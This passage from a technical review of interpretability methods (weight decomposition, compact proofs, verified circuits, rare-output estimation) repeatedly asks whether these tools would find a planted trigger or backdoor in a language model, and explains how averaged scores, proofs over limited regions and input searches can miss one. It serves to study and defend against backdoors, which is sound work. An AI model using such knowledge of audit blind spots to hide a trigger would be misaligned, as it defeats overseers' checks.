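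The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost", so the circuit works for more than one word. But when Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt through the six-piece circuit they had found for "The prince lost", it predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts a male pronoun unless the prompt indicates otherwise. If so, the "prince" circuit lacks the part that overrides this default because its prompt doesn't need it. This would be an ordinary case of the choice of prompt determining whether a mechanism is found.

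Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six-piece circuit leaves out much of the computation, and they expect the same of many published circuits found without adversarial masks. The circuit's failure under adversarial masks shows that pieces outside it can change the answer. But these masks can produce combinations of pieces that never occur in the intact model, much as patching a single direction can activate a dormant pathway. A natural prompt on which the circuit fails would be stronger evidence of a missing mechanism.

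### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece carries out one mechanism, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a piece in layer 2 that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its write vector so that it would raise the logit of the token "o" and the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face.

The edit worked, although the model's other predictions also changed somewhat. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained the same matrix with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds a small low-rank matrix to the existing weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA changed predictions on nearby text less than the hand edit did, but changed those on other text more. With 947 examples, it changed both less than the hand edit did. The researchers describe the emoticon task as cherry-picked, because the model happened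 to have a few pieces devoted to it.

An edit like this could also have side effects on inputs where the original piece was unimportant. A piece can be active on an input but unimportant if later layers don't use what it writes. The edited piece writes something that later layers do use, so it could start to affect the output on those inputs.

### Where an unused mechanism ends up

The decomposition can account for every weight without identifying every mechanism. Consider an invented matrix with one row, which outputs $3a+5b$, and suppose that $b$ is 0 throughout the training data. There are at least three ways to account for the unused 5:

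| Pieces | Remainder | Where the 5 is |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 5) | 0 | In a piece that is never important |
| (3, 5) | 0 | In the same piece as the 3 |
| (3, 0) | (0, 5) | In $\Delta$ |

All three options reproduce the output perfectly under every allowed mask and need at most one important piece per input. The penalty on $\Delta$ counts against the last option, but the objective doesn't distinguish between the other two.

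The difference matters if $b$ later equals 1. If the 5 has its own piece, the network that predicts importance was never trained on an input that needs that piece and may still give it an importance of 0. Running only the important pieces would then give $3a$ instead of $3a+5$. If the 5 shares a piece with the 3, the output will be right, but a researcher who described the piece from its training examples would know only how it responds to $a$.

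VPD left 28,940 of the 38,912 pieces "dead", meaning that their average importance was one in a million or less. Most of these are probably spare capacity. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number of live ones (defined slightly differently) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Adding more pieces is therefore unlikely to reveal mechanisms that the data don't use.

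But the definition of a dead piece could also cover rare mechanisms. The triggers in the Gaperon models appeared about once in every 40 to 80 million tokens of training text. A piece that was important at only one position each time the trigger appeared would have an average importance of 1/40 to 1/80 of the cutoff. Bushnaq and colleagues also generated descriptions for only the 10,000 most frequently active pieces, because the others had too few examples to describe reliably. They have a reason for using a cutoff, since very weak activity often has no meaning and there is typically a sharp gap between live and dead pieces.

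If the data contain a rare mechanism, VPD's objective can keep it where averaged patching scores would miss it. Suppose the model needs the mechanism at a fraction $p$ of positions, and leaving it out increases the mismatch there by $k$. If $\lambda$ is the penalty for each use, marking the mechanism's piece of the weights as important at those positions adds $p\lambda$ to the objective and removes $pk$. This lowers the objective whenever $k$ is greater than $\lambda$, however small $p$ is. With averaged patching, an edge that scores $s$ at those positions and zero elsewhere has an average score of $ps$, so it drops out of the circuit once $p$ is small enough.

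This advantage disappears at $p=0$, where both sides are 0. Very rare mechanisms may also be hard to learn in practice. The decomposition was trained on about 13 billion token positions, so a trigger as rare as Gaperon's would have appeared 160 to 330 times, or once in every 1,200 to 2,400 batches.

The penalty on the remainder $\Delta$ has such a large weight in the objective that it makes up about 24.0 of the final training loss of 24.6, even though the average squared entry of $\Delta$ is only 0.0000024. Removing $\Delta$ raises the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.72, so $\Delta$ has little effect on typical text from the Pile.

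However, an average can't show whether the effect is small everywhere or large in a few places. An increase in loss of 10 on one token in 1,000 would also raise the average by 0.01, and would mean the model gave the right token a probability about 22,000 times lower. Looking at the tokens with the largest increases would distinguish the two cases.

### How much data the decomposition has seen

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) used SPD to decompose GPT-2 Small on only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing the directions of one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport. But after they suppressed the golf direction, the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. The decomposition had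 found the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete, which neither sentence used.

Christensen and Smith note that the amount of data determines how much of the model a decomposition can explain. A worse problem, they write, is that if the data use only a small part of the model, training can turn the leftover pieces into a new mechanism that produces the right outputs in a way the original model doesn't. All the pieces still add up to the original weights, but the active ones no longer describe what the model does. To make this failure less likely, Christensen and Smith replaced random subsets of the layers during training, so that no piece could depend on the others being present. VPD uses a similar technique.

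Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using a small dataset when a researcher wants to study only one kind of behaviour. They expect this to take less compute but acknowledge that it would not find all of the model's pieces. A large dataset could also miss pieces, because it too contains only some of the text a model could receive.

They criticize activation-based methods partly because the resulting explanations make it hard to predict what a network will do on a different distribution. Their own reconstruction figures come from held-out text from the Pile, the collection they used to train both the model and the decomposition. These figures show that the decomposition works on new examples of familiar text, but not how well it would work on another kind of text.

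### Adversarial masks are not adversarial inputs

The word "adversarial" could suggest that VPD covers unusual inputs, but its optimiser changes only the masks. For each input $x$ in the data, the goal is

$$f\big(x \mid W'(r)\big)\approx f\big(x \mid W\big)\quad\text{for every allowed } r$$

where $W'(r)$ stands for the masked weights and $f$ for the model's output. The optimiser looks for a bad $r$ while $x$ stays fixed. An adversarial input would be a bad $x$, and if no training input activates a trigger, changing the masks on those inputs doesn't add one.

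Robustness to masks is also meant to let researchers combine explanations of individual inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a useless decomposition that has a separate piece for every training input. Each piece reproduces the model's output on its own input and has an importance of 0 on all the others. Running only the important piece always matches the model's output perfectly, but the decomposition is just a lookup table. Random and adversarial masks expose this because they leave some of the other pieces switched on, and those interfere with the output.

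On a new input, the full set of pieces and $\Delta$ still reproduces the model exactly, because they add up to its weights. But the prediction of which pieces are important may be wrong. In VPD, a single transformer makes this prediction from the model's activations. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Requiring the pieces and $\Delta$ to add up to the model's weights does not guarantee that such a large learned network will predict correctly on unfamiliar inputs.

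For any given input, researchers can check the prediction of which pieces matter by running only those pieces and comparing the result with the full model's output. They don't need to know the trigger, so they could run this check over large amounts of varied text. A large mismatch would suggest that the prediction had left out something the model was using. The check would produce many false alarms, because the pieces predicted to matter do noticeably worse than the full model even on ordinary text. It would also cover only the inputs someone tried, so a claim about every input in a set needs a proof.

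### When the pieces add up but their effects don't

All three versions assume that a network's mechanisms add up in its weights and that no input needs all of them. Braun and colleagues add the caveat "if such mechanisms exist", while Bushnaq and colleagues take for granted that networks have distinct parts that do different things on different inputs.

Even if the pieces of a decomposition sum to the model's weights, their effects on its output may not be additive. For example, if two pieces feed an AND gate, a list of important pieces would include both but wouldn't show that they work only in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar point about their circuit diagrams, which show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt but not the function that connects them.

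Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many different sets of pieces may describe the network equally well. They repeated VPD with different random seeds and matched each piece with the most similar piece from another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training and 1 for identical pieces. Before relying on a piece that seems to isolate a rare mechanism, researchers should therefore check that it has a counterpart in other runs.

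They also list more practical limitations. Rank is only a rough measure of how simple a piece is. Some mechanisms span several matrices, but the method for grouping pieces into larger units looks only at pieces that are important at the same token position. That method's main setting has also had little tuning. The largest obstacle is probably scale, since 67 million parameters is very small for a language model, and even the smallest Gaperon model is about 22 times larger.

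A more practical test would be to plant a trigger in a model as small as Bushnaq and colleagues' and decompose the model on text without the trigger. Researchers could then check whether the trigger's weights ended up in a separate dead piece, in a live piece with another function or in $\Delta$. A separate piece would be the most useful result, because its read and write vectors would hint at what activates it and what it does. However, the two ways of splitting the copying matrix show why this might not happen. If a part of the weights is never used on the data, nothing in the data favors splitting that part in a way that matches the mechanism.

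## Circuit claims proved for every input in a stated set

Testing a circuit on more inputs can reveal failures only on those inputs, while a proof can also cover inputs nobody has run. Which failures the proof rules out depends on what it claims.

### Four forms of claim

Let $d(x)$ be the size of the gap between the circuit's output and the model's on input $x$, for example the difference between their logits for the right answer. A claim that this gap is small can take four forms:

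| Form | Formula | What a missed mechanism could still do |
|---|---|---|
| On average over a distribution | $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal D}[d(x)]\le\delta$ | Change the output by up to $\delta/p$ on a fraction $p$ of inputs |
| For all but a stated fraction | $\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}[d(x)>\delta]\le\eta$ | Change the output by any amount on a fraction $\eta$ of inputs |
| For every member of a finite set | $d(x)\le\delta$ for all $x\in S$ | Anything on inputs outside $S$ |
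| Throughout a continuous region | $d(z)\le\delta$ for all $z\in Z$ | Anything on inputs outside $Z$ |

$S$ might be all the prompts a template can produce, and $Z$ might be every image whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a given photograph. Every form also allows changes of up to $\delta$ on any input, which can reverse an answer the model only narrowly prefers.

In the invented network from earlier, where one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, the circuit $\{h_1\}$ has an average gap of 0.01 and no gap on 99.9% of prompts. Claims of the first two forms can therefore be proved for a circuit that gives the wrong answer every time the trigger appears.

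The usual faithfulness score is weaker than the first form because it averages outputs before comparing them, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. The percentile bound by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso has the second form, but it holds with a stated confidence rather than with certainty.

When a set is finite and small enough, running the model on every input can prove a circuit claim for that set. The 15 IOI templates, with two name orders, 9,900 ordered pairs of names and eight objects, produce about 2.4 million prompts for each choice of place. GPT-2 Small could process them all. But if the test pairs every clean prompt with every corrupted one, there are more than 5 trillion pairs, even with only one place.

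### Finding the largest of four numbers

The number of possible inputs grows so quickly with input length that running them all soon becomes impossible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an understanding of how a network works to prove its accuracy with far less computation.

The models are small transformers trained to read four integers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP block. The 151 models, trained from different random seeds, averaged 99.92% accuracy on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

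At the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This explanation can fail for small numbers. Attending to a number from about 7 upwards raises that number's logit more than any other, but smaller numbers are not always copied correctly. This matters only when all four numbers are below 7, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

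The claim that Gross and colleagues prove is

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D}\big[M(x)=\max(x)\big]\ge b$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's answer and $\mathcal D$ gives every sequence the same probability. This is a claim about the model's accuracy, not about how well a circuit matches the model. The explanation of the mechanism serves to shorten the proof.

Each proof consists of a calculation that computes the number $b$ from the model's weights and an argument that, for any weights, $b$ can't exceed the model's true accuracy. The bound would therefore remain valid even if somebody had secretly planted a trigger in the weights.

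### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of doing the calculation. The table shows the brute-force proof, which runs the model on every sequence, and two shorter ones. The last column is the number of sequences for which the bound guarantees nothing.

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations | Sequences left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | about 140 trillion | about 13,000 |
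| Cubic | 95.31% | about 34 million | about 790,000 |
| Best sub-cubic proof reported | 70.2% | about 2 million | about 5 million |

The model is wrong on the 13,000 sequences in the first row. It is right on most of the sequences left over by the shorter proofs, but those proofs can't establish this.

The cubic proof relies on the attention head's output being a weighted average of what it copies from each position. The last number also has a small direct effect on the answer. Suppose the input is 50, 12, 31, 20. Gross and colleagues prove that the model must be right on this input if it is right on a group of simpler ones, such as 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 31, 31, 20. Each simpler sequence contains the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number.

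The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most $64^3$, or about 262,000. For each combination, it assumes the least favourable order. It also calculates the matrix products once and reuses them. Together, these steps make the proof require about 4 million times less computation than brute force.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. The head pays little attention to numbers well below the largest, so Gross and colleagues group these small numbers and assume the most harmful one is present. They also find the worst direct effect any last number could have and add it to every case.

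Pessimal ablation replaces the unexplained parts of the model with the most damaging values that any input could produce. VPD also searches for damaging combinations, using adversarial masks, but only on the inputs in the data.

Taking the worst case separately for each part can make the bound much too pessimistic. For example, suppose the output is the sum of $10y$ and $-10y$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. The sum is always 0, but adding the two minimums gives a lower bound of −10, because the first part reaches its minimum of 0 at $y=0$ and the second reaches its minimum of −10 at $y=1$.

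Gross and colleagues reduce this error by splitting one of the parts into its average and the deviations from that average. They add the average to the other part before looking for the minimum, and treat only the deviations separately. Without this step, the best sub-cubic bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%. Some of the other shortcuts lower it to 28.3% while saving hardly any computation in a model this small.

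### What a loose bound leaves open

A bound of 95.31% would still allow for a rare mechanism that gave wrong answers on 1% of sequences. However, the cubic proof either proves each sequence correct or leaves it unresolved, so researchers could in principle settle every case by running the model on only the unresolved 4.7%.

A low bound may mean that the explanation is inaccurate, or only that the proof makes crude assumptions about the worst case. There is some evidence that accuracy affects the bound. Several sub-cubic proofs approximate the head's attention scores with a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number attended to. Gross and colleagues found that bounds tended to be tighter for models whose scores were closer to this pattern, even when the proofs had the same length.

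The tightness of a bound can therefore help to grade an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising because they take many of the criteria into account. (Jaburi had contributed the text of one of the proofs to the earlier study.)

The biggest obstacle to proving such claims for deeper networks is that worst-case errors compound. The attention scores in the small transformer come from multiplying four matrices. Approximating the final product by a single pattern introduces little error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, to avoid multiplying them out, they had to assume that the four errors combined in the most damaging way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error,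 which made the accuracy bound useless.

With more layers, the proved limit on error could be much further above the real error. If an error can at most triple in each layer, the limit after ten layers is 59,049 times the original error, even if real errors hardly grow. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why small errors don't accumulate. Without one, a proof has to allow for them accumulating.

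### Adding proofs to circuit discovery

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses proofs while searching for a circuit, whereas a compact proof starts from a mechanism that people have already worked out. The paper relies on a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a specified region makes the network produce an output that meets a forbidden condition.

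They define two kinds of robust circuit. Let $f_G$ be the full network and $f_C(z\mid\alpha)$ the circuit's output on input $z$ when everything outside the circuit has the activations $\alpha$. A circuit is input-robust if

$$\|f_C(z\mid\alpha)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in Z$$

where $\alpha$ stays fixed. The region $Z$ consists of small neighbourhoods around a few chosen inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$.

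A circuit is patching-robust if

$$\|f_C(x_j\mid\alpha)-f_G(x_j)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } x_j \text{ and every } \alpha\in\mathcal H(Z)$$

where $\mathcal H(Z)$ contains all the activations outside the circuit that inputs in $Z$ can produce. The input to the circuit now stays fixed while the replacement activations vary. This extends resample ablation from a sample of corrupted inputs to every input in a region.

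Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the model and the circuit into a single network. To test input robustness, they feed the same input to both and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than $\delta$. To test patching robustness, they give the model and the circuit separate inputs and use the model's activations to replace those of the components outside the circuit.

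Their main search algorithm resembles ACDC, but it removes whole components instead of edges and replaces the threshold on the average change with a proof. It makes a removal permanent only if the verifier can prove that the circuit still meets the definition throughout the region.

### Results on small image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested four networks that process images of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and airport runways (TaxiNet). The circuits consisted of individual neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters, which detect local patterns, in the other three. The researchers usually found each circuit using three images and allowed every pixel to change slightly.

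For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with an ordinary test on the three images in place of the proof. They then asked the verifier how many of these baseline circuits were input-robust:

| Network | Components | Baseline circuit size | Verified circuit size | Baseline circuits that were robust | Time per verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
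| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The paper reports 31 neurons in the MNIST network, but its listed layer sizes add up to 34. The baseline took less than a third of a second per circuit. All the verified circuits are robust by construction.

The verified circuits are only slightly larger, so a few extra components are often enough to turn a circuit that works on three images into one that works throughout their neighbourhoods. But the baseline is weak, because it never tests the circuit on altered copies of the images. A search that included some altered copies might have found many of the same components with far less computation, though without a guarantee.

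The extra components also need not be rare mechanisms. As Hadad and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhoods in the MNIST experiment, the verified circuits grew from about 14.5 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network. Some of the extra neurons probably matter for certain altered images, but others may remain only because the verifier couldn't finish a proof within its limit of 45 seconds per query.

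For the three classification networks, the robustness certificate limits only how much the circuit's logit for the correct class can differ from the full network's. The tolerance was 2 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 5 for GTSRB. A circuit could stay within this limit and still choose a different class, because its logits for the other classes can be wrong by any amount. In another MNIST experiment, Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up by at least half of the original margin. Under this criterion, 73% of the baseline circuits were robust.

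The patching experiments gave similar results. Depending on the network, between 33% and 63% of circuits found with zero or average activations remained faithful for every replacement activation in the region. All the verified circuits did, but for CIFAR-10 they kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters (91%), so they explain little about which parts of the network matter.

### The trigger outside the region

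The invented network shows how a certificate can be correct and still miss the rare rule. Take the circuit $\{h_1\}$ with $h_2$ fixed at 0, and consider every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the ordinary prompt, where $s=1$ and $t=0$. The largest gap between the circuit and the network is

$$20\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\varepsilon-0.5)$$

For any $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5, the gap is zero, so a verifier could prove that the circuit is perfect throughout the region. The gap reaches 2 at $\varepsilon=0.6$ and 10 at $\varepsilon=1$, where the region includes the trigger. The proof rules out any missed mechanism inside the region whose effect exceeds the tolerance, but it does not cover the trigger just outside.

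The choice of replacement activations matters too. Suppose the region surrounds a triggered prompt instead, with $s$ and $t$ both within 0.01 of 1. Then $h_2$ always lies between 0.49 and 0.51. If the circuit $\{h_1\}$ receives replacement activations from this region, its output on the triggered prompt stays between −6.2 and −5.8, close to the network's −6. As in the earlier "cancelled" case, the circuit is patching-robust, with a tolerance of 0.2, even though it leaves out $h_2$, the unit that reverses the answer.

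Testing input robustness with $h_2$ fixed at 0 exposes the omission, because the circuit then outputs about 4. But if $h_2$ were fixed at 0.5, the circuit would pass this test too. Hadad and colleagues used zero in their input-robustness experiments, which suits a unit that is normally off but may be a poor choice for a component whose normal output is far from zero, as Miller and colleagues showed for the position signal.

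Small neighbourhoods make more sense for images than for text, because a slightly altered photograph is still a photograph. A language model's input is a sequence of separate tokens, so a region around a prompt's embeddings would contain many points that match no text. It would also normally exclude the same prompt with a trigger phrase added. A finite set of prompts would be a more natural target for a proof about a language model.

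The method is also far from the scale of a language model. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, and GPT-2 Small has about 12,000 times as many. The main difficulty is that each query becomes harder as the network grows. The algorithm needs only one query per component, but for networks with ReLU units the general problem of answering such a query is NP-hard, so no known method can solve it efficiently in every case. Hadad and colleagues expect their approach to extend to larger models as verifiers improve.

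### Proofs and redundant parts

A circuit proved faithful can still leave out one branch of an OR gate. Hadad and colleagues also look for the smallest possible circuit, which makes this omission more likely.

However, one of their methods, a search for blocking sets, could help. A blocking set is a group of components from which every faithful circuit needs at least one. The two branches of an OR gate form such a set, so a researcher who reads the list of blocking sets, and not just the final circuit, will see both branches.

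This relationship holds only if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, which is not true in general. For example, if $v_1$ alone gives the right answer, and the effects of $v_2$ and $v_3$ cancel, then $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ are both faithful but $\{v_1,v_2\}$ is not.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds when a circuit must be robust to changes in both its input and its replacement activations, the region of allowed activations includes the region of allowed inputs, and the possible activations can be mixed freely. The last requirement is hard to meet because activations produced by the same input are normally related. In their experiments on single MNIST images, they searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons.

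### Estimating the probability of a rare output

When a proof is impractical, researchers can try to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs. Ordinary sampling needs too many prompts to do this, just as it does to find a rare trigger. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods intended to improve on sampling with only 65,536 model runs each.

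The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of random text, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code and English words. The goal in each case was to estimate the probability that a particular token would be the model's top prediction. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and the reference values came from running each model on about 4.3 billion samples.

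Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the rare output. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of a prompt and $q(x)$ is its probability under a distribution that favours promising prompts, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]\right]$$

where $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the model outputs the target token $t$ and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling. For example, suppose an output occurs only when a prompt contains a word found in one prompt in 100,000. If the researchers put the word in half of their samples, each hit receives a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. Half of the samples are hits, so the average is the correct 0.00001.

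The difficulty is finding which prompts to favour. One method uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit, treating the positions independently. The other changes a prompt one token at a time, using gradients to suggest the changes, and can find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary activations without looking for an input that produces the output. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the difference between the target's logit and the highest logit, and estimates how often this difference would reach zero. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), works as follows:

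1. Run the model on $n$ random prompts and record the final activation for each.
2. Choose a direction that moves the activation towards producing the target token.
3. Split each activation into its part along this direction and the rest.
4. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ artificial activations, and count how many would produce the target.

With 65,536 prompts, this creates about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are roughly independent.

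Both kinds of input search did better than QLD, which did better than the bell curve method. The bell curve method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The search that treated positions independently worked better on the smaller models, while the search that could find combinations worked better on the larger ones.

Input search can still fail badly. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output. Treating the outputs as random, however, gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

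Neither approach is certain to find a planted trigger. In the invented network, every output on a sample without triggers is 4, which leaves no variation to extrapolate from. The gradient with respect to $t$ is also zero, so an input search can't use it to detect that $t$ matters. With GELU in place of ReLU, the gradient would be nonzero, and a search for negative outputs would quickly try the trigger.

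The estimate also depends on the distribution of inputs. If nine tokens are drawn independently and uniformly from the 48,262 in these models' vocabulary, the chance that they form one particular nine-token phrase is about 1 in $10^{42}$. A behaviour could have a probability that small even though anyone who knows the phrase can trigger it at will. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to include any input the model might receive in deployment, and defining the dangerous behaviour so strictly that the model couldn't exhibit it by accident.

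### A new comparison in 2026

Wu and Hilton's scoring rule can't handle estimates of exactly zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities, which researchers wouldn't have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) replaced the rule with one that accepts zeros and lets researchers choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

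They also proposed a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. If $s$ is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, the target wins when $s$ reaches 0. For a series of rising thresholds $L_1,\dots,L_K$, with $L_K=0$ and $L_0=-\infty$,

$$\Pr(s\ge 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

For example, the method could split a probability of one in a million into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, it discards the activations with the lowest scores, copies the others and moves the copies slightly. It uses a fitted distribution to keep the copies close to activations that ordinary prompts produce.

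On the same benchmark, input search often found no example of the rarest outputs and returned zero. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD beat the new method because it tends to overestimate.

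The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest outputs. An output with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of about 48%.

Parulekar and Liu stress that their estimates don't certify a model as safe. The fitted distribution may be wrong, and it may produce activations that don't correspond to any real text. The same problem arises when patching a single direction activates a pathway that no prompt uses. Both studies also test only models with at most four layers, using random text made of independent tokens and single-token outputs.

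Even an accurate estimate would give only the probability of a behaviour under the chosen distribution, and would not identify the circuit behind it. But the methods could apply to circuits if the rare event were a disagreement between the circuit and the model. Hadad and colleagues run the two side by side as a single network, which makes such a disagreement a property of that network's output. Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tried applying the methods to circuits in this way.

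Input search would have an advantage here over extrapolation, which would provide only a number. Any disagreement the search found would come with a prompt on which researchers could look for the missing part.
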